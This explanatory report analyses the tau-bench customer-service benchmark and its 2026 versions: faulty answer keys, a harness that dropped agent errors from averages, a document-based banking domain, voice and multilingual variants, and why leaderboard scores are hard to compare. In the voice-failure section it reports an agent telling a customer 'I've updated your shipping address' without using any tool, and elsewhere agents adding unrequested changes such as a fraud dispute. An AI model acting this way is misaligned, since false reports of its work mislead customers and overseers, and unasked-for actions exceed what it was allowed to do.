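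*Tau3 Bench*, a guide to running the benchmark, reports more than 75 fixes across airline, retail and banking, but Sierra's announcement describes fixes in airline, retail and telecom. If each fix concerned a different task, the fixes would affect more than a quarter of the tasks in the guide's three domains. The releases before and after the fixes share a package name and can't run in the same software environment, so anyone measuring the effect of the fixes has to install each release separately and run the same model on both.

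Telecom seems to have needed the least correction. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used software to check tasks from 168 benchmarks. It found minor faults in five of the 114 telecom tasks and major faults in none. By comparison, it found major faults in 77 of the 225 tasks in Aider Polyglot, a coding benchmark. An automated audit can miss faults, but the program that generates the telecom tasks also checks that each one has a working solution.

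While translating the benchmark in 2026, Yano and colleagues at the Japanese company SB Intuitions and at Nagoya University still found that 6 of the 50 airline tasks and 12 of the 114 retail tasks in the English original were invalid. In one airline task, the customer wants a flight of at most three hours, including any layover, but the answer key included one that takes seven and a half hours. In another, the expected total for upcoming flights included flights the customer had already cancelled. One retail task's key lacked a required action, which had ended up in the next task's key, so both were wrong.

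The researchers found these tasks by running GLM-5.2 three times on each task and examining those it failed at least twice. They would have missed any faulty task that GLM-5.2 passed at least twice, so the true number of faulty tasks could be higher. They didn't examine the telecom tasks for such faults.

The faults had a large effect on the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model. In English, it passed 95.1% of its trials on the 41 airline tasks that needed no changes, but 27.8% on the six invalid ones. If it had done as well on the invalid tasks as on the unchanged ones, its airline score would have been about eight points higher. It passed 77.8% of its trials on the repaired tasks, but those conversations were in Japanese, in which it scored about ten points lower on the unchanged tasks, so the comparison probably understates the effect of the repairs.

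The retail results are less clear. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, passed 69.4% of its English trials on the 12 invalid tasks, so many of them could be passed. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 58.3% of its trials before the repairs and 61.1% afterwards, a difference of one trial in 36. GLM-5.2's pass rate rose from 44.4% to 77.8%, but the researchers had chosen the tasks because GLM-5.2 failed them, so it would probably have done somewhat better on a second attempt even without the repairs.

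### Failed trials that disappeared from the average

Yano and colleagues also found a fault in how the harness calculates an agent's score. Sometimes a model returns an empty reply or writes a tool call in broken JSON, the text format the software expects. The harness treats both as infrastructure errors, like a dropped connection. It retries up to three times and, if the error persists, leaves the trial out of the average.

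If an agent passes c of n trials and the harness drops e of the failed ones, its score is c / (n − e) instead of c / n. Suppose an agent passes 30 of 100 trials, makes the wrong changes in 10 and breaks down in the other 60. If the harness drops those 60, it reports a score of 30 out of 40, or 75%, though the agent passed only 30% of the trials.

In their own version, the researchers count a trial as a failure if the agent causes the error, and discard it only if the simulated user does. They also applied this rule to the English tasks without changing the tasks. The table shows the original score, then the corrected score, for six of the 11 models they compared.

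| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 93.3 → 28.7 | 85.3 → 50.9 | 98.7 → 52.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 77.3 → 74.0 | 86.7 → 72.2 | 96.5 → 80.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 68.0 → 62.7 | 75.7 → 64.3 | 83.0 → 76.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 72.7 → 80.0 | 83.0 → 82.5 | 91.2 → 88.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 89.3 → 87.3 | 84.2 → 80.7 | 98.8 → 98.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.3 → 87.3 | 84.5 → 81.3 | 82.7 → 85.1 |

Qwen3.5-4B had the highest airline score of all 11 models under the original rule and the lowest under the corrected one. Half of its 150 airline trials ended with an empty reply.

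Empty replies can't explain the whole difference. In telecom, 38 of the model's 342 trials ended with one. Leaving out those 38 failures would raise a score of 52.0% to only 58.5%, far below the reported 98.7%. The broken tool calls and the extra attempts presumably account for most of the rest.

Most of the stronger models' scores changed by less than four points, and some went up. Counting more trials as failures can't raise a score, so the increases must come from variation between runs or from discarding trials that the simulated user had spoiled. Kimi-K3's airline score rose by seven points, which shows how large such differences can be with only three trials per task.

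Repeating a trial is fair after a real connection failure but not after an empty reply, which would have left a customer without help. Published scores should therefore include the number of trials the harness dropped and the reason for each. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether dropped trials inflated a small model's high score on the original harness.

### Which comparisons still hold?

The original airline tasks are a poor basis for ranking strong models. GPT-5 moved from last to first of three after Amazon corrected the tasks, so a lead of a few points on the original version means little. Even in the set that Yano and colleagues examined, six bad tasks lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by about eight points, which is more than the gap between many leading models.

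Comparing airline scores from different releases is also risky. Amazon's corrections raised the scores of three unchanged models by 9 to 34 points. If an older model was scored in 2024 and a newer one on tau3-bench, part of the apparent progress may come from the corrections. Measuring the models' actual progress would require running both on the same version.

Retail scores are more reliable because fewer of the answer keys were wrong. Amazon's corrections raised retail scores by three to nine points, which is enough to reorder models with similar scores but too little to cast doubt on GPT-4o's 41-point lead over GPT-3.5 in the original paper.

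The finding that GPT-4o needed the airline policy document also stands, since the runs with and without it used the same tasks and answer keys. Where a key contradicts the policy, the document can only have made the expected outcome harder to reach, so these errors would have reduced its measured benefit.

Comparisons between strong models are least affected in telecom, because the tasks have few faults and the scoring correction barely changed most of those models' results. But small models' telecom scores can be badly inflated. Qwen3.5-4B appeared to match GLM-5.2 until its errors were counted as failures, which put it 46 points behind. The same problem could affect research on training small models, since a method could raise the reported score just by causing errors in trials the model would have failed anyway.

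The do-nothing agent's airline score of 38% applies only to the original answer keys. Amazon's corrections removed every required change from four airline tasks and added required changes to four others that had none. An agent that does nothing might therefore score about the same on the corrected set, but it would pass a different group of tasks.

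## What do the 2026 versions add with documents, speech and other languages?

Unlike the earlier releases, tau3-bench has a banking domain where the agent doesn't get all the rules at the start, and a voice version where the customer speaks instead of typing. Several research groups have also adapted the conversations, and sometimes the whole simulated business, to other languages.

All these versions still grade mainly by the final state, but other parts of the design had to change.

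| Part of the design | Documents | Speech | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading | Final database state, as before | Final state as before, but a language model checks for required facts | Final state, with some expected values translated |
| Simulated user | Also follows if-then rules | Speaks, interrupts and gets distracted | Speaks or writes the new language |
| Policy | A short general policy, with the rest in documents | As before, with advice to have callers spell names | In English or translated, depending on the benchmark |

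### Rules and tools hidden in documents

Shi and colleagues built the banking domain around a fictional company, Rho-Bank. The domain's 698 documents contain about 195,000 tokens and cover 21 product categories, including current accounts, savings and credit cards. Some describe products to customers, while others are internal instructions for staff. A task requires an average of 9.5 tool calls, with a maximum of 33, and information from an average of 18.6 documents.

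The agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51 appear only in the documents, under names like `apply_credit_card_account_flag_6147`, which an agent could hardly guess. After finding a name, the agent has to unlock the tool before calling it. If it never finds the right document, it can't make the change, however well it handles the conversation.

The researchers had language models invent the bank's products as structured data, such as fees and interest rates, and then write articles that each contained some of these values. The researchers can use the structured data to check that only one account fits a customer's wishes. They wrote the tasks with help from language models, and two reviewers who had not worked on the tasks checked each expected outcome.

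### From a search to a fee waiver

One customer, Yuki Nakamura, wants to close her Platinum Rewards Card because the annual fee is too high. She would keep it if the bank waived the fee for a year, but she doesn't know this is possible and is instructed not to ask for it.

A good agent searches for the rules on closing a card and finds the bank's internal "Credit Card Retention Protocol", which has four steps:

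1. Check that the customer can close the card. She must have no pending disputes, replacement cards or unpaid balance, and the account must be old enough.
2. Check whether she gave a reason for closing the card in the past year. If so, make no offers and proceed with the closure.
3. Ask why she wants to close it, and record the reason.
4. Respond to that reason. If the problem is the annual fee, offer to waive it for a year if she has been a customer for at least two years. Otherwise, offer a card without a fee.

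Nakamura proves her identity by giving any two of her date of birth, email address, phone number and address. The agent then unlocks and uses seven tools. It uses the first two to check for disputes and replacement cards, and the third shows that she owes $75. She agrees to pay this from her current account, and the agent uses a fourth tool to make the payment. It uses the next two to check for earlier closure requests and record `annual_fee` as her reason.

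She opened the account on November 10, 2022, and the simulated date is November 14, 2025, so she qualifies for the waiver. She accepts the offer, and the agent uses the seventh tool to waive the fee until November 14, 2026. In the correct final database, the card is still open, the balance is zero, and the records include her reason and the waiver.

An agent fails if it closes the card, as Nakamura first asks. It also fails if it records her reason as `not_using_card`, an easy mistake because she says the fee is too high "for how often I use the card these days".

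The unlocking step may also make it possible to detect skipped lookups, which the database check misses in the older domains. Rho-Bank's policy warns agents not to unlock tools they won't use because this "causes issues in database logging". This suggests that the database records each unlocking. If so, an agent that never unlocked the dispute tool would leave the database in a different final state.

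### Finding the documents and using them

At launch, the highest pass^1 was 25.5%, which GPT-5.2 reached by exploring the documents through a terminal. The same setup had a pass^4 of 9.3%. The highest pass^4 was 13.4%, which GPT-5.2 reached with a different search method.

Shi and colleagues compared three ways of searching:

- *Embedding search* converts the agent's query and the documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then returns the ten closest documents.
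- *Keyword search*, using a standard formula called BM25, returns the ten documents that best match the words in the query.
- *Terminal search* stores the documents as files, which the agent explores with ordinary Unix commands such as `grep`.

In another test, the agent received exactly the documents it needed and did no searching. The table gives pass^1 as a percentage for the five models at high reasoning effort. The embedding column is for Qwen3, the better of the two embedding models.

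| Agent | Embedding | Keyword | Terminal | Documents supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.7 | 24.5 | 25.5 | 32.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.6 | 17.8 | 24.7 | 39.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.8 | 16.8 | 22.4 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18.6 | 18.6 | 20.6 | 36.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.9 | 13.7 | 15.7 | 33.3 |

Giving the agent the documents raised GPT-5.2's score by about seven points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 15, removing about a tenth of GPT-5.2's failures and a fifth of Opus's. At least for these models, most of the difficulty therefore lies in using the documents. Sierra's announcement describes a rise from about 25% to 40%, but those two figures belong to different models.

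Another customer, Jordan Chen, shows why having the documents isn't enough. He wants to close a savings account, open a business account, close a current account and open a new savings account, in that order. But the bank won't open a business account for anyone with a closed account. To open the new savings account, he also needs an existing account that is at least 14 days old, and closing the current account would leave him with only a 12-day-old one. The agent has to combine rules from separate documents and persuade him to open both new accounts before closing the old ones.

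The researchers used language models to explain and group the failures. About 23% involved inefficient searching or unjustified assumptions, such as recommending credit cards to a customer who had asked which *account* paid the highest referral bonus. Another 14.5% involved products that affect one another, and 5% involved doing things in the wrong order. In 4%, the agent accepted a customer's claim without checking it. These four groups account for less than half of the failures.

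With embedding search, GPT-5.2 also completed more tasks than Opus, although it retrieved only 45% of the necessary documents, compared with 58% for Opus.

Errors by the simulated user explain little of the low scores. Human annotators found user errors serious enough to prevent success in only 4 of 194 conversations. The simulated user's instructions include rules for important moments. For example, after the agent has frozen all three cards, the user reveals that one lost card was in a jacket pocket.

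### Which search method works best?

Terminal search had the highest average score, at 19.2%, against about 17% for each of the others. These averages include GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off, which did slightly better with embedding search. The older GPT-4o did worst with terminal search, at 5.2%, so the advantage depends on whether the agent can plan its own search.

For GPT-5.2 at high effort, the terminal was hardly worth the expense. It beat embedding search by less than one task out of 97, but it cost $2.15 per task instead of $1.01. The median reply took more than three minutes, compared with 21 seconds for Opus, which is probably longer than a customer would wait in a chat.

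When the prompt contained all 698 documents, so that no search was needed, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro completed about 12% and 11% of the tasks, fewer than with any search method. Without any documents, agents completed about 1–2%. This is close to the expected score for an agent that knows nothing about the bank, because two of the 97 tasks test whether an agent avoids inventing an answer that isn't in the documents.

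Sierra later tested 11 model variants on Shi and colleagues' banking tasks, giving each all three search methods at once. GPT-5.5 came first, with a pass^1 of 37.4% and a pass^4 of 20.6%. Sierra compares that pass^4 with GPT-5.2's 9.3%, a gain of about 11 points, but the gain over the best launch result, 13.4%, is about 7 points. The choice of search methods also differed, so some of the improvement may not come from the model. Jain and Sandhu used other simulated users and got somewhat higher banking results for GPT-5.5.

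GPT-5.5 searched about nine times per task, roughly half as often as GPT-5.2, but its queries were more precise. According to Sierra, the strongest agents search again when the conversation changes direction, while weaker ones rely on what they found at the start. Some agents also make the right changes but then spoil the result by adding unrequested ones, such as a fraud dispute when the customer asked only for a replacement card.

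### Simulating a phone call

Tau-Voice tests *full-duplex* agents, which can listen and speak at the same time. Ray and colleagues divide each call into 200-millisecond slices. In each slice, the agent and the simulated caller exchange sound, which can be silence, so either can start talking while the other is still speaking.

Because the simulated clock doesn't have to match real time, GPT-4.1, which writes the caller's words, can take several seconds to choose a reply without creating a pause in the call. A speech generator then reads the words aloud in one of seven voices with different accents and speaking styles. The caller's model reads a transcript of the agent's speech instead of listening to it, so bad pronunciation can't confuse the caller.

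Ray and colleagues ran every task under two sets of conditions:

| | Clean | Realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Accent | American | Various |
| Background | Silent | Traffic or chatter, with sudden noises about once a minute |
| Connection | Phone-quality sound | Phone-quality sound, with muffling and about 2% of the audio missing |
| Caller | Waits for a turn | Interrupts, coughs, says "mm-hmm" and talks to other people |

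In the realistic version, a language model decides every two seconds whether the caller should interrupt the agent. Another decides whether the caller should say something like "mm-hmm", which shows that the caller is listening and doesn't need an answer.

A retail call about exchanging a jigsaw puzzle shows how this can go wrong. The agent cut in with "Hello!" while the caller was explaining the problem. A minute later, the caller interrupted to say they should deal with the puzzle first. The agent stopped talking, as it should, but then said nothing for five seconds. It also replied "Sure, take your time" when the caller said "Give me a moment" to someone else. It correctly kept talking when the caller said "mm-hmm".

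The 278 tasks come from retail, airline and telecom. The agent gets extra instructions to have callers spell out names and email addresses. A language model judges whether the agent communicated the required facts, because an exact string search would unfairly fail an agent that says an amount in words.

### Results for voice agents in March 2026

Each voice cell in the table gives the percentage of tasks completed with clean audio, then with realistic audio. The last two rows show text agents for comparison.

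| Agent | Retail | Airline | Telecom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 45 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 20 → 18 | 31 → 26 |
| OpenAI | 71 → 45 | 48 → 40 | 28 → 21 | 49 → 35 |
| xAI | 48 → 39 | 46 → 36 | 58 → 40 | 51 → 38 |
| GPT-5, text | 81 | 83 | 90 | 85 |
| GPT-4.1, text | 76 | 53 | 34 | 54 |

Even in clean audio, the best voice agent was 34 points behind GPT-5. Much of this gap may come from the voice agent's lack of time to reason, rather than from having to listen and speak. GPT-5 is a different model, and it can reason for a long time before it replies, whereas a voice agent that did so would leave the caller in silence. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before replying, was only three points ahead of the best voice agent.

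The drop from clean to realistic audio is better evidence of the effect of noise, accents and interruptions, because each model was tested under both conditions. The drop ranged from about five points for Google's agent to 14 for OpenAI's. The researchers ran the retail tasks twice under each condition, and on those tasks all three agents' scores fell by too much to attribute to chance.

They also added the difficulties one at a time in the retail tasks. On average, accents lowered the score by ten points, interruptions and other turn-taking behavior by seven, and noise by four. xAI's agent lost 18 points with accents alone, while Google's lost one. A company could therefore choose an agent that works well for its American callers but badly for others. Since a speech generator produced the accents, tests with real speakers would be needed to confirm this.

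None of the agents was good at every part of a conversation. OpenAI's agent responded fastest, taking 0.9 seconds on average to answer or to stop talking when interrupted, but it ignored only 6% of the sounds that needed no response, such as coughs and "mm-hmm". xAI's agent ignored 57% of them but interrupted the caller 84 times for every 100 of the caller's turns. Google's agent was the most likely to leave a caller without a reply.

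### Misheard names and other failures

A voice agent has to find the customer's account before it can do anything else. If it mishears one letter of an email address, the lookup fails and it can't open the customer's order. Ray and colleagues found that agents often got names and addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out. After several failed attempts, some agents stopped responding.

Two people reviewed 91 failed calls and identified the first critical error in each to find out whether the agent or the simulated caller had caused the failure. The calls came from two groups of tasks. In the first, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 had both succeeded in text, but most voice agents failed in clean audio. In the second, most voice agents succeeded in clean audio but failed in realistic audio.

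| First critical error | Failed in clean audio | Failed in realistic audio |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reasoned wrongly | 13 | 16 |
| Agent misheard | 10 | 16 |
| Agent invented something | 6 | 6 |
| Agent didn't respond | 1 | 4 |
| Agent ran out of time | 4 | 1 |
| Simulated caller made an error | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 43 | 48 |

The agent was responsible for 79% of the failures in the first group and 90% in the second. In the first group, the simulated caller was responsible for about one failure in five, which is too many to ignore when comparing agents with similar scores. The reviewers initially agreed on 76 of the 91 calls and settled the rest by discussion. The percentages may not apply to all failed calls, because the researchers chose tasks that agents could complete in text or in clean audio.

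Ray and colleagues call authentication the dominant bottleneck, but their published counts don't list it separately. Mishearing was no more common than faulty reasoning in either group. Better speech recognition wouldn't have prevented one failure, in which the agent told the customer "I've updated your shipping address" without having used any tool.

### Newer voice scores

Voice agents appear to have improved a great deal since March. In September, *τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 150 tasks in each of six languages. The scores below are averages over the six languages.

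| Agent | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | 75 |
| GPT-realtime-2, highest reasoning effort | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high effort | 54 |
| GPT-realtime-2, minimal effort | 41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal effort | 36 |

The best realistic score in March was 38%, but the two tests aren't directly comparable. The newer one uses 50 tasks from each domain and uses GPT-5.5 instead of GPT-4.1 to write the caller's words.

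Grok's calls also lasted 24.7 minutes on average, about twice as long as the other agents' calls. Ray and colleagues limited calls to 20 minutes in the March test. If both studies measured time in the same way, that limit would have cut off many of Grok's successful calls before they succeeded. A customer might prefer an agent that fails quickly and transfers the call over one that takes 25 minutes to process a return.

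The two models tested at two levels of reasoning effort both did better with more reasoning, but they responded more slowly. At the highest level, GPT-realtime-2's task completion rate was 15 percentage points higher, and its average reaction time rose from 1.1 to 1.4 seconds. Turn-taking remained poor. Each agent interrupted the caller at least once in 75–90% of its calls, though the calls lasted 12 minutes or more and gave it many chances to interrupt.

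### Three ways to change the language

Researchers who translate a customer-service test have to decide which parts to translate, because the customer, the policy, the tools and the database all contain language. Three projects in 2026 made different choices.

| Benchmark | Languages besides English | Form | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau-Multilingual | Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin | Speech | The caller's language, voice, name and contact details |
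| SEATauBench | Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Filipino | Text | The conversation, tool descriptions or the whole domain, in separate tests |
| J-tau | Japanese | Text | The whole domain, including names, places and currency |

Tau-Multilingual keeps the tasks, policies and tools in English, and native speakers review the callers. In the Hindi version, Allison Reeves becomes Neha Gupta, and a caller spelling a name says "R for Rajdhani". One caller speaks fast Hindi mixed with English, while another speaks patiently and uses more Urdu words.

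Across 4,500 calls, the agents' average scores in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi were within 3.2 points of English. Their task completion rate was 14.7 points lower in Korean than in English, and 8.4 points lower in Mandarin. In a significance test that left out Grok and included a second trial for the other agents, the gaps were 18.8 and 9.5 points.

Errors with names caused much of the difference. Agents using OpenAI's and Google's models found the customer's account in 81–85% of English calls, but in only 26–56% of Korean calls and 60–74% of Mandarin calls. Korean and Mandarin speakers give their family name first, and agents often entered it as the given name. This happened even when a Mandarin-speaking caller correctly spelled the name in the Latin alphabet.

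Text agents completed 82.0% of the same tasks in Korean, about twice the voice agents' 40.9%. The two groups used different models, but the result shows that most of the Korean tasks were solvable. The voice agents' large loss seems to come from handling Korean speech and names, not from a faulty translation of the tasks.

An agent can also complete the task while speaking the language badly. Native reviewers heard agents speaking Korean read out tool names such as `check_sim_status`, and one Portuguese phrase literally meant that no flight had "yet been flown". Grok completed the most tasks in every language but had the lowest score for natural and accurate speech. The database grade does not measure speech quality, so Ray and colleagues score it separately.

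Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026), in *SEATauBench*, changed one part of the test at a time to find where agents perform worse. They used the language model Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite for the translations and tested three agents: GPT-5-mini, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-235B.

| What is in the new language | Average pass^1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% |
| The conversation | 61% |
| The tool descriptions | 55% |
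| The conversation, tools, policy and records | 51% |

Changing only the language of the conversation made almost no difference. This fits tau-Multilingual's results for Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi, where the policies and tools also stayed in English. The 55% average for tool descriptions covers only two of the three agents, so it can't be compared directly with the other averages.

The drop to 51% is more informative, and its size varied by language, with an average of 58% in Mandarin but 45% in Thai. Retail was Qwen3-235B's best domain in English, at 59%, but its worst, at 25%, once the whole domain was in another language. English results are therefore a poor guide to which domain will be hardest for a particular agent in other languages.

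Agents caused only part of the decline. A language model acting as judge found critical errors by the simulated user in 21% of the English runs and 23–31% of the runs in fully translated domains. The experiments also used the translations before native speakers had corrected them. Those speakers found only four serious mistakes in about 1,000 passages, but one wrong word in a policy or tool description can affect many tasks.

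### How translation creates false failures

For J-tau, Yano and colleagues translated all three older domains with Gemini 3.1 Pro, using a glossary to keep technical terms consistent. They then replaced American names, addresses and airports with Japanese ones, and dollars with yen. New York's JFK, for instance, became Tokyo's Haneda. Experts reviewed the policies in all three domains, and the customers' instructions in airline and retail.

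The Japanese version required changes even to small details. One customer wanted to fly to "the West Coast", which became Japan's Tohoku region. Another spoke imperfect English because her first language was French, so the researchers changed her first language to Chinese. In 22 retail tasks, they had to tell the simulated user the customer's name, because a user ID in the Latin alphabet doesn't show which Japanese characters the name uses.

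To see what would happen without these changes, Yano and colleagues also made a Japanese version with Nguyen and colleagues' translation software. In that version, Daiki Johnson, the retail customer with the air purifier, gives his name in katakana, the script Japanese uses for foreign names (ダイキ・ジョンソン), but the database still lists him as "Daiki Johnson". GLM-5.2 enters the name as he wrote it, and the tool doesn't find him.

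A Japanese company would not consider this the agent's mistake, because its database would contain the name in a Japanese script. GLM-5.2 recovers by asking whether the name is spelled "Daiki Johnson", and it passes. An agent that gave up after the first error would fail because of the translation.

A similar mismatch caused most of the false retail failures. When another customer cancels an order, GLM-5.2 follows the translated tool description and gives the reason as 不要になった ("no longer needed"). The tool accepts only the English phrase, so it returns an error. GLM-5.2 tries again with the same words, gets the same error and transfers the customer to a human, so it fails the task.

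Yano and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol judge whether the agent, the simulated user or the benchmark caused each retail failure. Each row covers 342 trials.

| Agent | Version | Passed | Agent's fault | User's fault | Benchmark's fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | J-tau | 279 | 23 | 36 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Machine translation | 256 | 18 | 14 | 54 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | J-tau | 291 | 29 | 16 | 6 |
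| Qwen3.5-397B | Machine translation | 236 | 36 | 14 | 56 |

The benchmark itself caused more than half of each agent's failures in the machine-translated version. Some of these failures also involved faulty tasks that J-tau repaired, so translation does not explain all of the difference between the two versions. In telecom, the benchmark caused almost no false failures in either version.

The comparison doesn't prove that the five published versions of SEATauBench have the same fault. Nguyen and colleagues describe software that converts translated values back into English before a tool runs. The software evidently didn't convert the cancellation reason in the Japanese version, which Yano and colleagues made themselves. But the fault shows that a tool can reject a correct answer in a translated test, and the resulting low score can look like weak language skills.

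### How well agents do in Japanese

Of the 18 models Yano and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5 had the highest overall score in Japanese, completing 90.7% of the airline tasks, 84.5% of the retail tasks and 99.4% of the telecom tasks. For some of the other models, the researchers also published English scores on the tasks that needed only translation and changes to local details. Each cell shows the English score, then the Japanese one.

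| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 94.3 → 91.1 | 82.9 → 80.4 | 98.2 → 98.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.1 → 85.4 | 82.5 → 85.4 | 85.1 → 90.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 93.5 → 83.7 | 90.0 → 82.9 | 98.5 → 96.2 |
| Kimi-K3 | 87.0 → 73.2 | 84.2 → 47.5 | 88.9 → 67.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.9 → 52.8 | 72.1 → 35.4 | 80.1 → 50.0 |

The strongest models lost little in most domains, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better in Japanese in two domains. The small Qwen3.5-9B lost at least 30 points in every domain. The even smaller Qwen3.5-4B sometimes switched to another language halfway through a conversation. It also entered a customer's family name as her given name, the same mistake voice agents made in Korean. This error is the agent's fault, because J-tau's database contains the name in Japanese.

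Kimi-K3's large drop is partly an artefact of the original system prompt, which includes an instruction to produce valid JSON that only the tool calls need. In Japanese, Kimi-K3 often took this instruction too literally and sent the customer JSON instead of an ordinary message. When the researchers removed the instruction, its Japanese telecom score rose from 67.0% to 84.8%, close to its English score.

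Translating the simulated user's general guidelines into Japanese also led it to make more mistakes. In J-tau's retail domain, the simulated user caused 36 of GLM-5.2's failures when it had the Japanese guidelines, mostly by ending the conversation before the agent had finished. With the guidelines in English and an instruction to speak Japanese, it caused 12, and GLM-5.2 passed 305 trials instead of 279. Yano and colleagues kept the Japanese guidelines so that the whole benchmark would be in Japanese, and they expect the problem to shrink as the models that simulate the user improve.

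## How do current agents score, and what does training on such tasks achieve?

In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. By late 2026, several models complete more than 80% of the tasks in both domains and almost all of the telecom tasks. Most of the rise in retail and telecom scores is real progress, but much of the rise in airline scores comes from corrections to the tasks. Researchers also train agents in these simulated businesses, which makes it harder to judge from a high score how well an agent would serve customers in general.

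### Scores in late 2026

Yano and colleagues ran 11 models on the English tasks to compare with their Japanese results. Each model attempted every task three times, and its own empty replies and broken tool calls counted as failures. The table shows the success rates, in percent, of the six models with the highest averages.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 86.7 | 88.9 | 98.5 |
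| GLM-5.2 | 87.3 | 80.7 | 98.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.3 | 85.4 | 97.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.3 | 81.3 | 85.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.3 | 85.7 | 92.7 |
| Kimi-K3 | 80.0 | 82.5 | 88.9 |

GLM-5.2 plays the simulated user in the Japanese version, and probably in the English runs too, since the paper names no other user for them. If so, one of the six agents was talking to a copy of itself. This doesn't seem to have helped it, at least in Japanese, where the simulated user made critical errors in 24% of conversations with the GLM-5.2 agent and in 18–22% of those with two Qwen agents.

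Claude and Gemini models appear only in the Japanese results, which Claude Fable 5 leads. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 81.3% of the airline tasks, 77.5% of the retail tasks and 84.5% of the telecom tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 84.0%, 78.9% and 79.5%, respectively.

GPT-5.6 Sol's telecom score is 12 points below the 96.7% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 a year earlier. A newer model from the same company is unlikely to be that much worse at the same tasks, so the simulated user or the default reasoning settings may explain the difference.

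Telecom also gives the clearest evidence of progress. *MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a November 2024 version of GPT-4o on the telecom tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the simulated user. GPT-4o completed 24.1% of them, 74 points below Qwen3.5-397B's score. Differences in the simulated user and corrections to the tasks probably don't explain most of this gap, because changing the simulated user moved GPT-5.5's telecom score by only 13 points and the telecom tasks had few faults to correct.

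In retail, the leading models score about 20 to 28 points higher than GPT-4o did in 2024. Amazon's corrections to the benchmark raised the retail scores of unchanged models by at most nine points, so most of this rise is probably real improvement.

Scores on the original airline tasks barely reflect how much agents have improved. Zhao and colleagues measured the November GPT-4o at 45.5% on them, and the much stronger GPT-5 scored 45.3% in Amazon's audit. GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the corrected tasks. Zhao's test and Amazon's used different simulated users, but the faulty answer keys are the most likely reason the two models looked equal.

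### Why published scores often can't be compared

A tau-bench score depends on the setup as well as the model. The table shows how much a model's score has shifted when researchers changed part of the setup but kept the model the same.

| What changed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Task corrections | GPT-5's airline score rose from 45% to 79% |
| Simulated user | GPT-5.5's average ranged from 64% to 80% |
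| Treatment of the agent's errors | Qwen3.5-4B's telecom score fell from 99% to 52% |
| Release | GPT-4o's retail score was 63% on tau-bench and 67% on tau2-bench |

Several of these changes can occur together. In the English reruns, gpt-oss-120b completed 85.7% of the retail trials, which implies a pass^4 of at least 54%. But Saeidi and colleagues report that their small trained models beat gpt-oss-120b by "over 10%" on retail pass^4, and their main results list a best score of 16.5%, which would put gpt-oss-120b at 15% or lower. The two teams used different releases of the tasks, and Yano and colleagues ran the model at high reasoning effort.

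The choice of leaderboard also matters. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs one that uses Qwen3-235B as the simulated user, according to Yano and colleagues. In their Japanese conversations, Qwen3-235B made critical errors about twice as often as GLM-5.2.

The model behind a name can change too. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, report several cases from their own testing. Together AI, a company that hosts models, replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name, so runs from before and after the switch aren't comparable. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to various hosts, could serve a model at one numerical precision for one call and a lower precision for the next. Labels such as "high" reasoning effort also mean different things. In these tests, "high" meant 4,096 reasoning tokens for Claude, but OpenAI doesn't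 publish the equivalent figure.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor and colleagues built the HAL leaderboard to remove some of these differences by running every model in the same software. For the original airline tasks, they used two harnesses, tau-bench's own tool-calling agent and a general-purpose one they also used for coding and for reproducing scientific papers.

The table shows results, in percent, from the project's leaderboard page, *TAU-bench Airline*. For some runs, the harness is inferred from cost. The general-purpose harness cost about twice as much as the tool-calling one with o4-mini and DeepSeek V3, so for each of the other models, the more expensive run is listed as the general-purpose one.

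| Model | Tool-calling harness | General-purpose harness |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, high effort | 56 | 18 |
| o3 | 54 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50 | 54 |
| GPT-5 | 48 | 30 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44 | 56 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 44 | 18 |

Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 are two points, or one task, apart with the tool-calling harness and 24 points apart with the general-purpose one. All three OpenAI models scored lower with the general-purpose harness, while both Claude models scored slightly higher. The general-purpose results alone could therefore overstate Claude's advantage at customer service, because the OpenAI models may simply have handled that harness badly.

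HAL has stopped adding models to this leaderboard, so it is now more useful as evidence about harnesses than as a ranking. The newest models on it date from August 2025.

The leaderboard originally included a third agent, which came with tau-bench's official code. It was a *few-shot* agent, meaning its prompt contained worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues had spent about $1,000 running it when they found, by searching the transcripts with a language model, that some of these examples were tasks from the test itself. They discarded the results and, in December 2025, removed the agent from the leaderboard.

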